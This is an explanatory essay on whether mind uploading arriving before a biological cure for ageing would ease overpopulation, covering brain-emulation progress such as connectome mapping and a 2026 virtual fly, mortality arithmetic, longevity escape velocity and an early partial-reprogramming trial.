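# Mind uploading before biological immortality: effects on population, resources and space settlement

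## The argument and the terms it uses

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology that would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Some writers on the far future think it could arrive before medicine can stop bodies from ageing. They argue that this would ease overpopulation and save resources, because people living in computers would need little room, and that it would make settling other planets much less urgent.

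The argument has five premises, though the fifth is really its conclusion:

1. Uploading can work. A computer can run a model of a particular person's brain that keeps that person's memories and character.
2. It could arrive before biological immortality, meaning before anyone has a body whose risk of death no longer rises with age.
3. Many people would take it.
4. People in virtual worlds need less room and fewer resources than people in bodies.
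5. So population pressure falls, and settling space becomes less urgent.

The step from 4 to 5 is weaker than it looks, because premise 4 is about how much one person uses, while the conclusion is about total use, which also depends on how many people there are. If an upload needed a tenth of what an embodied person (a human in a biological body) needs, but there were twenty times as many uploads as there are embodied people now, total use would double.

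### Uploading and virtual worlds

Mind uploading is technically called whole brain emulation. It means scanning a brain and running a model that reproduces its causal processes, not just the person's outward behaviour. A program trained on somebody's letters might sound like them for an hour, but it is not an emulation because it contains no model of their brain. An upload is a person who runs as an emulation of one particular human, though some doubt that a computer can house a person.

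Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, an FAQ they have revised since the late 1990s, describes what uploading would require. A scan would have to record which of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons connect to which (a map called the connectome), along with the strength and stability of each connection. Researchers would then need a model of how each kind of neuron turns its inputs into outputs and how it changes with learning. They would also need a powerful computer and some link to the outside world or to a virtual one, which the FAQ treats as the easy part. Nobody can upload a human brain today.

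Some proposed scans would destroy the brain, for instance by slicing it for an electron microscope, and others would leave it intact. If the scan destroys the brain and the operators start one upload, the upload replaces the embodied person in a one-for-one move. If the brain survives, there are two people, the embodied person and the upload. Because an upload is software, somebody could also copy it by starting a second one from the same scan or from the running upload. Humanity+ says one advantage of uploading is that a person could live "much more economically" without physical food, housing or transport. It also warns that uploads could multiply very fast by copying themselves, and that resources could soon run short without regulation.

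Uploads could live at a different pace from ours. Humanity+ imagines a computer a thousand times more powerful than a brain, on which an upload would think a thousand times faster. The upload would then experience a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. Anyone forecasting how much an upload uses "per year" has to specify whether they mean calendar or subjective years.

In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2022) defines a virtual world as an interactive, computer-generated space and argues that life in one could in principle be as good as life outside it. He imagines a crowded and degraded planet where families ask whether to move their lives into a virtual world, as families once asked whether to emigrate, and he thinks the reasonable answer may often be yes. This is about as direct a statement of premise 3 as the literature offers, and crowding is one of the motives.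 Part of the attraction is space. A Taipei Times (2022) article on the book mentioned a virtual mansion for everyone, or even a virtual planet.

But much of what Chalmers describes is virtual reality for people with bodies, who use headsets now and may use brain implants later. They still need real food, drink and exercise, as Chalmers told the Taipei Times, and they need a real room to sit in. A headset might let its wearer skip a flight or live in a smaller house. Only an upload, whose sensory input comes entirely from the virtual world, could do without physical food and housing, so the case for premise 4 depends on uploads.

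### Grades of life extension

"Immortality" covers several quite different prospects, and premise 2 mentions only one of them.

The mildest is slower ageing. *Tragedy and delight*, a paper on the ethics of decelerated ageing, explains that it would make age-related illness rarer at any given age and also lengthen life. People would still grow old and die, but later, and how much later is disputed. In *Escape Velocity*, Aubrey de Grey (2004), who campaigns for research against ageing, recounted a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair put the achievable gain in lifespan at a modest 30% or so, which would take a life of 80 years to 104. The bioethicist Leon Kass replied that modest success in science often leads to advances far beyond what anyone expected. De Grey wants that outcome and Kass fears it, but de Grey thought Kass won the exchange.

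De Grey's title refers to longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. A woman of 70 who can expect 15 more years would ordinarily have a little over 14 left at 71. At escape velocity she would still have at least 15 at 71, and at 72, for as long as medicine kept up the pace. Escape velocity therefore describes a rate of progress. Her body may still be ageing, and if the research stalls, her remaining life expectancy will start to fall again.

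Biologists call an organism biologically immortal if its death rate from ageing stays level or falls as it gets older, according to Max More's *Transhumanism does not require immortality*. Some animals, such as the jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii*, meet this definition. More, whose definition of transhumanism Humanity+ adopted, dislikes the term because a level death rate can still be high. A creature whose risk of death stopped rising at 50% a year would qualify, but would have about a 3% chance of living another five years. The argument about overpopulation requires a risk that is low as well as level. Even then, people could die from accidents, violence and some diseases. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes a stricter idea, "medical immortality", which rules out death from disease as well as from ageing, but a person with it could still die from accidents or violence.

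Literal immortality would mean never dying. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes a life that need not end from one that cannot end even if the person living it wants it to. He thinks most advocates of life extension want the first, and More calls the second a nightmare. Literal immortality may also be physically impossible, because the matter and energy within our reach are finite on the cosmological models that Humanity+ takes as standard.

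Uploading does not fit neatly on this scale. An upload has no cells to age, and regular backups would also protect it from accidents, though it would lose any experiences since the last backup. More thinks this might bring people close to a practical freedom from death if survival depends on psychological continuity and not on keeping the same body, but many people reject that condition. An upload with good backups would therefore be harder to kill than a biologically immortal human, even though uploading is supposed to be a forerunner of biological immortality.

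### Three senses of "precursor"

Part of the oddity comes from the word "precursor", which may mean only that uploading comes before biological immortality. Premise 2 covers only that order and leaves open what people do afterwards. If a cure for ageing arrived two decades after uploading, people could go back to preferring bodies, and the relief from crowding might last only about that long.

They may instead mean that uploading replaces life extension, so people leave their bodies for good and the medical project loses its urgency. According to the podcast Mortality Matters, the philosopher John Martin Fischer treats the two as rival routes to the same end, with de Grey representing the biological route and the futurist Ray Kurzweil the non-biological one.

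Uploading may instead be a bridge that keeps a mind safe until it can have a repaired or new body. More's backups work this way, with a stored personality starting again in a new physical form. The New Atlantis lists a cloned human body and brain, along with a future supercomputer, as possible destinations for an uploaded mind. In an article at Centauri Dreams (2014), a site about interstellar travel, emulated minds travel to another star, where living humans grow up and the emulations' knowledge is passed on by teaching or wired into biological brains. Brain preservation, chemically fixing or cooling a brain at death so that its structure lasts, could serve either purpose, because a later generation might repair the brain or scan it.

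Premise 5 holds only if uploading replaces the biological body. On the bridge reading, everyone who uploads will have a body again later, and in the Centauri Dreams version, uploading is a way to settle space.

### Births, deaths and moves

A population grows when births outnumber deaths and shrinks when deaths outnumber births. For example, a town of 10,000 people with 100 births and 100 deaths a year stays the same size if no one moves in or out. If medicine abolished death and the number of births stayed the same, the town would gain 100 people a year, all of whom would need housing and food.

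Suppose instead that the 100 people who would have died each year upload just before death. The town's physical population stays at 10,000, the same as if they had died, whereas a cure for ageing would have made it grow. The computers gain 100 residents a year, so the total number of people, physical and uploaded, rises as fast as it would under biological immortality.

In *Population & Demographics*, a short web page on the consequences of uploading, Joe Strout (1994) argued that if people have their children in biological form and upload as their bodies fail, uploading will not slow population growth and will probably speed it up. He thought artificial realities could still relieve some of the crowding, because they can contain more space than their hardware takes up, and he imagined billions of people living in an orbiting computer made of a cubic kilometre of circuitry. But he also expected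 uploads to be the first to settle the solar system. For the number of biological bodies to fall below today's, people would have to upload young, before having children, or have fewer children.

In the long run, births affect population size more than lifespans do, because children have children of their own. "Childbirth is the exponent in the equation," More told Inverse. If an upload can copy itself, each copy counts as a birth but requires no pregnancy or childhood.

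### Where people make the argument

The plainest version of the argument is in *What exactly IS the overpopulation argument (in regards to immortality)?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and future technology. Raemon asked why people there seemed so untroubled by the idea of ending death in a crowded world. He exempted uploads from the worry because computers take up so little space that he was content to ignore it. If physical humans never died, he argued, their numbers would grow exponentially unless they gave up having children or parents agreed to die. He didn't think the size of space solved the problem, because another species might be expanding for the same reason and the two would eventually fight over what was left. He also wanted humanity to go into space out of curiosity, not because it had run out of room. Another commenter supplied premise 4, suggesting that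 people on a "silicon substrate" would probably consume far less than natural humans.

In the most important reply, a commenter asked whether Raemon had read the economist Robin Hanson, who, the commenter wrote, argues very convincingly that uploads will end in a "Malthusian equilibrium". This term, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, means that the population grows until income is just enough to sustain each person. The commenter added that uploads would get there "much more rapidly than a biological immortality scenario". Raemon was picturing the uploading of people who already exist, whereas the objection assumes that uploads can be copied and that whoever gains by copying them will do so.

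Raemon asked for a link and got one, but the point he added to his post was about physical humans. A user called FAWS had pointed out that even if nobody ever dies, a population has a ceiling as long as couples average fewer than two children. At 1.99 children per couple, 10 billion people have 9.95 billion children, who have about 9.9 billion, and the total never exceeds 200 times the original number. Raemon left his remark about uploads unchanged, although FAWS's ceiling depends on a limit to births, and uploads can be copied as many times as the hardware allows.

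Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers nearly the same technology in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) but reaches a different conclusion. His "digital people" are computer simulations of specific people in virtual environments, and his central case is the uploaded human. He agrees that computing could be their only material need. He dismisses avoiding death, the usual reason for interest in the subject, as "small potatoes". He is more impressed that digital people could be copied and sped up, which could set off explosive economic growth. Their numbers could grow with the economy until they had to leave the solar system for more energy and metal. Because they could live anywhere a computer runs, they would find space much easier to settle than biological humans would. He thinks their population might become "staggeringly large".

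Karnofsky's companion *Digital People FAQ*, on his blog Cold Takes, tells a story of how this might begin. A few tens of thousands of people have themselves scanned. The scan does them no harm, and some of them later exchange emails with their digital versions, so each upload adds a person to the population. By law, each digital person starts with a prepaid server contract that runs for at least a century from the biological original's date of birth, and anyone who wants to make a copy or have a digital child must buy the newcomer a long contract too. Digital people still come to outnumber biological ones. Karnofsky offers the story as an illustration, tilted towards the optimistic and the familiar. It proves nothing about what would happen, but it does show that requiring people to pay for each newcomer is a weak limit on numbers if the newcomers can earn enough to cover their own costs.

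Karnofsky and Raemon hardly disagree about premise 4, but they differ over whether the number of uploads would stay close to the number of people who uploaded. That depends on who is allowed to make copies, who profits from them and how much a copy costs to run.

"What it takes to upload a particular person" tests premise 1. "What it takes to stop a body from ageing" and "Which could come first" test premise 2. Premise 3 depends largely on whether people would expect to survive the procedure, which is the subject of "Whether an upload is a survivor, and how to count uploads". However, Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that some would accept it even if they lost their old brains. "Energy, hardware and land" gives figures for premise 4. Three sections address premise 5, covering population without copying, population with copying, and whether people in virtual worlds would still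 settle space.

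## What it takes to upload a particular person

Premise 1 makes two separate claims: that a computer can run a working model of a human brain, and that the model can be of a particular person, with that person's memories and character. Neuroscientists have made a lot of progress on modelling brains, mostly those of worms, fish and flies, but far less on modelling a particular individual.

### Simulation and emulation

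The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses definitions of simulation and emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation can use any method that gives the same outputs as the brain from the same starting state and inputs. An emulation must also reproduce the brain's causal processes, down to some chosen level of detail.

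Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the structure of the writer's brain. An emulation would contain the physical trace of the memory, or would report that it had no such memory.

Nobody knows whether a faithful emulation needs only neurons and synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) or also hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and even individual molecules. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons proposes four minimum requirements: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model meets all four. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models from 0 to 3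 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

### From a brain to a wiring map

The scan starts with a brain that is dead or about to die. Technicians treat it with chemicals that preserve its structure, then remove it from the skull. If this goes well, the result is a firm block of tissue with every cell and synapse still in place. If the chemicals reach some region late or unevenly, its structure may decay before they can preserve it. Neurons also stop firing permanently at this step, so researchers must already have recorded anything they need to know about how the brain behaved in life.

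Scanners that leave a brain alive, such as MRI machines, cannot pick out single synapses. With present methods, uploading would therefore destroy the brain, and anyone who uploaded would lose their body.

Microscopes cannot image deep into solid tissue, so the next step is to slice the block or expand it. For electron microscopy, machines cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent in nappies, which swells the tissue up to twenty times in each direction. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, but after twentyfold swelling, two points that were 10 nanometres apart are 200 nanometres apart. Both methods can damage the evidence, because a lost or torn section breaks the fibres that ran through it and uneven swelling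 distorts distances.

The next step is imaging at a resolution of roughly 10 to 15 nanometres, which is fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres and see individual synapses. A fruit fly's brain is the size of a poppy seed, but Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million pictures for the fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of images, enough to fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives, although new compression methods can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128.

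The worst failure at this stage is to leave something out. Electron microscopes produce greyscale images of shapes, which show that two neurons meet at a synapse but little about which chemicals cross it or which receptors are on the other side. Both help determine how strong the connection is. Researchers can stain expanded tissue for particular proteins, but they have to choose which ones, and a bad choice could be permanent because the person has only one brain.

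Software then traces each neuron from image to image. It sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges several into one, and people have to find and correct the mistakes. Schons estimates that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches. At 40 hours each, proofreading the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million people a year of full-time work. AI is quickly reducing the work. PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. The non-profit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of protein tags, so that neighbouring fibres show up in different colours. Schons reports that many experts expect proofreading to be largely solved soon.

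The result is the connectome. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a table with a row and a column for every neuron. The entry A(i,j) is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and it can carry a minus sign if those synapses inhibit neuron i.

### From a wiring map to a working model

That table leaves out much of what a model needs. Mineault's list of missing items includes the exact strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it and the neurons' electrical properties. Modellers have to infer all of this from other evidence.

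The simplest approach is to treat all neurons as identical. Philip Shiu and colleagues did this for the fruit fly in 2024. In their model, each neuron adds up its incoming signals while the running total leaks away, and when the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Every neuron had the same threshold and the same timing. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was

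w(i,j) = k × A(i,j)

where k was a single constant for the whole brain, which they set by trial and error. They then switched on the neurons that taste sugar. The activity that spread through the wiring matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, which is impressive for a model this crude. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, as Schons points out.

A better approach is to tune each simulated neuron to recordings of what the original did in life, but few such recordings exist. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. Schons calculates that a full recording of a human brain would need 17.2 trillion readings a second (86 billion neurons, 200 times a second each). The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second each, which is 1/860,000 of that rate.

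Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, then applying the results to big brains that they can only map after death. Any human upload would probably depend on this approach working, but an experiment on worms gives some reason for doubt. Randi and colleagues activated neurons directly and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often failed to follow the anatomical wiring, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals that travel outside synapses. Worms rely unusually heavily on such signals, so the mismatch may be smaller in mammals.

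Running the model takes a lot of hardware (see "Energy, hardware and land"), but computing power is no longer the main obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real time, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. It showed that computers can pass signals among that many units, but the wiring was largely guesswork. The team extrapolated it from an MRI scan, far too coarse to show single cells, of one researcher's brain. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. There is no reason to think the simulation contained any of that researcher's memories.

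Finally, the model needs senses and a body. Programmers have to turn events in a virtual world into the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of other neurons into movement. For a human, they would also have to supply hormones and other signals from the body. Mistakes at this step are easy to miss because a virtual body can look lifelike without a brain model. The fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies realistically, controlled by an artificial neural network trained to copy real flies' movements.

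### How far each species has come, and what it costs

Zanichelli and colleagues follow five species. The table gives their figures, with Schons's neuron counts for the mouse and the human.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% |
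| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Most of the brain, but not reliably cell by cell |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | Tiny samples from patients |

Sceptics often cite the worm *C. elegans*, which nobody has emulated yet, although biologists published its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of combining sections from five animals. The most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of its neurons in detail and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards attractive chemicals, but little else. Schons replies that the missing ingredient is data on activity. A crawling worm swings its head and twists its body so fast that no current software can track all the cells. The worm is therefore a weaker test case than its small size suggests, although the attempts to emulate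 it do show that a wiring map alone is not enough.

The zebrafish may be the first animal with both kinds of data from one individual. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva for about two hours, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the finished map in 2026. Hundreds of scientists took six years to map the fly's brain, according to MIT's McGovern Institute.

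For mice there are only models of brain regions, including one of about 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully proofread 104. A Stanford group plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data it will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) raises doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Training a model to match recordings would not by itself make it an emulation.

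The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm map to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than a fly's. For mice and other rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the total cost would have to fall to about a cent per neuron.

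Schons thinks automatic proofreading could account for much of that difference. Scaling up from the mouse, he estimates that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. His optimistic budget for the first complete human emulation is only tens of billions, so he must also be assuming cheaper scanning. The price of each additional map matters most to the population argument, because everyone who uploads needs their own scan. At $10 billion each, scanning a million people would cost $10 quadrillion. Uploading that many people would barely reduce overcrowding, so the price would have to keep falling long after the first successful emulation.

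### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand, cleaning its antennae and eating a slice of banana, with flickering neurons shown beside it. Michael Andregg, who runs the company, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). He credited most of this to the wiring, but said the fly could not form long-term memories.

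The company published a technical account two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined up parts that other researchers had made. The brain was the model by Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 identical neurons and 50 million connections. The body was NeuroMechFly, a jointed figure based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds the software went round a loop:

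1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust landing on an antenna, activated the matching sensory neurons.
2. The activity spread through the brain model.
3. The software read a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Some stood for turning, one for walking forward and others for grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers that engineers had trained beforehand to imitate flies moved the legs, and the movement changed what the fly sensed next.

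A real fly has more than a thousand of those command-carrying neurons. Eon Systems acknowledged choosing some of the links between brain and body by hand, and described the visual system's activity as "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour. It also warned against treating the fly as proof that wiring alone can account for everything a fly does. These caveats are fair, but far fewer people will have read them than saw the headline. The technical account also contains no explanation of the 91% figure.

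Critics focused on the body. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the trained controllers would make almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, look like a fly. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly. It also wants them to check whether an upload carries an individual's memories, and by its standards Eon had a generic model.

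The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston made a similar point about the controllers, arguing that a three-line script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. He also objected to the word "upload", because saying that someone has uploaded a fly means that a particular fly is now in the computer, just as an uploaded photo is the photo. Andregg answered critics by saying that uploading comes in degrees, but Zeleznikow-Johnston noted that this would make the Shiu model a partial upload even before Eon gave it a body.

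Kenneth Hayworth, a fly neuroscientist and longtime advocate of brain preservation, called the video misleading. He thinks the field still lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves, and that compiling one will take many years, possibly decades.

The critics were right about the word, since the demonstration did not even involve one particular fly. The brain's wiring and the body's shape came from different animals. It is harder to say how much the wiring contributed. Andregg's claim that much of a fly's behaviour comes from its connections has some support from the original work by Shiu and colleagues, which had no simulated body that could have accounted for the results. An obvious check would be to scramble the connections and see whether the fly did any worse in the same demonstration.

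A newer map of a male fly covers the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, as well as the brain. It includes more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. With the nerve cord, modellers can in principle connect the brain to the body through the fly's own wiring instead of a few hand-picked signals. Hobbyists soon had the virtual fly playing video games, including Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demos whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensing to moving. In some, he found, the wiring was irrelevant because the programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of it. The Beat Saber player had learned one song and could not play others. Mineault wrote that, as of September 2026, flies had not been uploaded.

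Eon also said it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The largest finished map of mouse brain wiring covers about 0.2% of the brain, and current projects aim for 2 or 3%.

### Learning over hours and days

Even a perfect scan records a brain at a single moment, and a person has to go on changing afterwards. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, but they know much less about how experience alters a brain. Lasting memories depend on synapses strengthening and weakening over minutes and hours, and on neurons growing new synapses and losing old ones over days and weeks.

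Researchers have worked out rules for some of these changes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. But these rules come largely from stimulating cells in the laboratory, and it is unclear how well they describe the brain in everyday life.

Finding better rules is difficult because electron microscopes need dead tissue and can image each synapse only once. Ideally, researchers would watch the same synapses in a living brain for days in that much detail. Recordings of living neurons are also too short. In every species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, they were shorter than the animal's lifespan by a factor of at least 100 to 1,000. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity only up to about 20 seconds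 ahead. Predicting two minutes ahead would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

An upload whose connections never changed might respond sensibly for a few seconds or minutes, using its memories from before the scan, but it would retain nothing it experienced afterwards. People with severe amnesia live with something similar, although they can usually still learn new skills and habits.

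Rules that were nearly right would cause a different problem, because their errors would compound. If a model strengthened some synapses 1% too much every day and nothing corrected it, after a year they would be about 38 times too strong. Brains have mechanisms that keep activity within bounds, but modellers would have to get those right too. Benzodiazepines such as diazepam give some idea of how delicate learning is, since they can stop people forming new memories while they are still able to walk and talk. An upload with slightly wrong rules might likewise seem fine at first and then gradually turn into someone else. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, a year of drift would take less than nine hours.

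The rules are probably similar from one person to the next, so researchers might have to work out most of them only once. Genes and hormones affect learning, so the rules would need some adjustment for each person, but that should take much less work than starting again each time.

### A human brain, or one person's

Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. He calls moving a whole identity onto a computer "yet another step up the speculation ladder".

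Pooling data from many animals could lose much of what makes each one different. Worms have unusually uniform nervous systems, yet as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex. Genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left or right. A model averaged over many flies might show no preference, or one that none of the flies had. A fair first test of personal emulation would be to scan a fly that favours left turns and see whether its emulation does too.

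The zebrafish project provides a small hint about how well data from other individuals can replace data from the one being modelled. Immer and colleagues trained a network to predict brain activity in the fish that the project had recorded. Training it on two other fish first did not improve its predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that a single attempt is weak evidence about whether the approach can work.

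Nobody will be able to record all of a living person's neurons, so uploading someone will require data from others. The scan could supply the person's own wiring, and perhaps the proteins at each synapse. The rest would have to come from general rules learned from other people and animals. This might be enough if the scan captures most of what makes people different from one another. Otherwise the upload would have one person's wiring and an average person's way of using it, and it might believe that it was the original. Family members could question it about private memories, as in the diary example, but they could test only the memories they shared with the original.

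A generic emulation would be a major achievement in neuroscience, but it would not relieve crowding. It would not replace any living person, so just as many people would need housing and food. It would be an additional mind that needed electricity, and if it could do useful work, somebody would have a reason to run more emulations.

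## What it takes to stop a body from ageing

Premise 2, that uploading comes before biological immortality, depends on how hard it is to stop ageing as well as how hard it is to copy brains. Human death rates follow a simple pattern through most of adult life, so it is fairly easy to say what a cure for ageing would have to change.

### The Gompertz law

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of dying grows exponentially with age. It doubles about every eight years. If a person's risk at 35 is 1 in 1,000 a year, the annual risk at a later age x is roughly

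risk(x) = 1/1,000 × 2^((x − 35)/8)

A treatment that stopped ageing at 35 would remove the last part of the formula and keep the risk at 1 in 1,000 permanently. The table shows how that would affect a group of 35-year-olds.

| Age | Annual risk with ageing | Still alive with ageing | Still alive at a constant 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 51 | 0.4% | 97% | 98% |
| 67 | 1.6% | 84% | 97% |
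| 83 | 6.4% | 48% | 95% |
| 99 | 26% | 5% | 94% |

If people had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, they would live another 1,000 years on average. About 10% would die in the first century and half within 693 years, while 37% would live more than 1,000 years. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, estimates that accidents alone would kill anyone many times over before the universe ended.

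The formula also explains why ordinary medicine adds so little at the end of life. A drug that halved the risk of death at every age would give a 78-year-old the risk of an untreated 70-year-old, but that risk would keep doubling at the same rate, so the drug would add about eight years. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in many rich countries, and by the same arithmetic, curing all of it would add a little over three years.

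Twentieth-century medicine mostly helped people reach old age. Brookings' *The physiological limits of life* compares Italian men in the first and last quarters of the century. Far more of the later group survived to high ages, but a 95-year-old in 1999 was in essentially the same state as one in 1900. People now start old age healthier but then decline faster, so they have lost that advantage by 95.

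The exponential rise in death rates seems to stop at the very end of life. Researchers who followed nearly 4,000 Italians aged 105 and over found that their death rates had levelled out, according to BioEdge's *The difficult bit is surviving to 100. After that, it's cruising* (2026). The level rate is still high, as More warned it could be, and roughly half of people that old die within a year.

Some kinds of ageing may also be much harder to reverse than others. Researchers at the Skolkovo Institute in Moscow modelled how long people would live if doctors could cure every cause of ageing except the random DNA mutations that build up in cells. They estimated a typical life of 146 to 194 years (Hughes, 2026, *We've found the true limit on how long humans can live*). The model's median lifespan was 1,759 years without the mutations and 156 with them, according to a Chinese-language report (楊,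 2026, *挑戰生命極限？*). The main limits on lifespan were neurons and heart muscle cells, which hardly ever divide and so cannot replace damaged neighbours. The researchers describe the result as a theoretical bound, not a forecast. If they are roughly right, a cure for ageing has to include the brain, which surgeons cannot replace as they might a liver.

### Longevity escape velocity

Medicine could stop the rise in the risk of death gradually. At longevity escape velocity, medicine reduces the risk as fast as ageing increases it. De Grey took the increase to be about 10% per year of age, so that the risk doubles about every seven years, and concluded that the risk at every age would have to fall by about 10% per calendar year.

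Suppose a woman of 60 has a 1% risk of dying in the next year, and that risk rises by 10% with each year of age. If medicine does not improve, her risk at 70 will be 1% × 1.1^10, or 2.6%. If medicine lowers the risk at every age by 2% a year, hers will be 2.1% at 70. If medicine lowers it by 10% a year, her risk will change each year by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so at 70 it will be 0.9%, slightly lower than at 60.

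De Grey expected therapies against ageing to arrive in rounds. He sorted the damage that accumulates in and around cells into seven types, and wanted to repair it instead of slowing it down. If the first therapies added 30% to a healthy life, they would give people about 20 more years, which researchers could use to develop the next round. If the first round arrived in 2050, a man who was 60 then could still be in good health when the second arrived in 2070, but a man who was 80 might already be too frail to last that long. De Grey therefore thought that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

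The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has yet repaired a whole ageing human or animal body. In 2004 de Grey proposed a test that he thought would convince the public. Researchers would treat mice that had lived two-thirds of a normal lifespan and treble their remaining time. A mouse from a strain that usually lives three years would start treatment at two and live to five. He thought success was highly likely within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year. Nobody had produced such mice ten years later, though his programme never had that much money. He put human therapies at least 25 years away and possibly 100, so 2029 at the earliest and possibly 2104.

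Escape velocity also requires success in every vital organ, for as long as people want to stay alive. A therapy that renewed everything except the arteries would leave its users to die of strokes and heart attacks. A 10% annual fall would also be hard to sustain, because after 50 years the risk at each age would have to be about a two-hundredth of its starting level. By then doctors would be treating people older than anyone in history, with kinds of damage no one had seen before. De Grey answered that research would be intense enough to anticipate these problems. It might be, but researchers would have to do most of that work on animals, which age differently from humans.

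### The first trial of partial reprogramming

In April 2026 an ophthalmologist in Glendale, California, injected an experimental gene therapy called ER-100 into the left eye of a man in his early seventies. The man had advanced glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, and could see only about half of what was in front of him, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). Life Biosciences (2026), the company behind the trial, announced the treatment in June. David Sinclair, a biologist who co-founded the company and helped invent the therapy, once estimated that lifespan could be increased by about 30%. He now hopes the therapy will be a first step towards reversing ageing altogether.

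ER-100 builds on work by the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka, who used four genes to turn adult cells back into something like embryonic cells, which can become any cell in the body. That would be disastrous in a working eye, because a nerve cell that lost its identity would no longer carry signals. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) describes partial reprogramming, which aims to restore some features of a young cell and stop before the cell loses its identity. ER-100 uses three of the four genes. A virus carries them into the retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. The patient then takes the antibiotic doxycycline daily for eight weeks to switch the genes on. The genes switch off when the patient stops taking it.

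The main danger is that reprogramming could make some cells cancerous. The longevity researcher Matt Kaeberlein told Ledford that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high", and that the eye is a sensible place to start because a mistake there is less likely to kill the patient.

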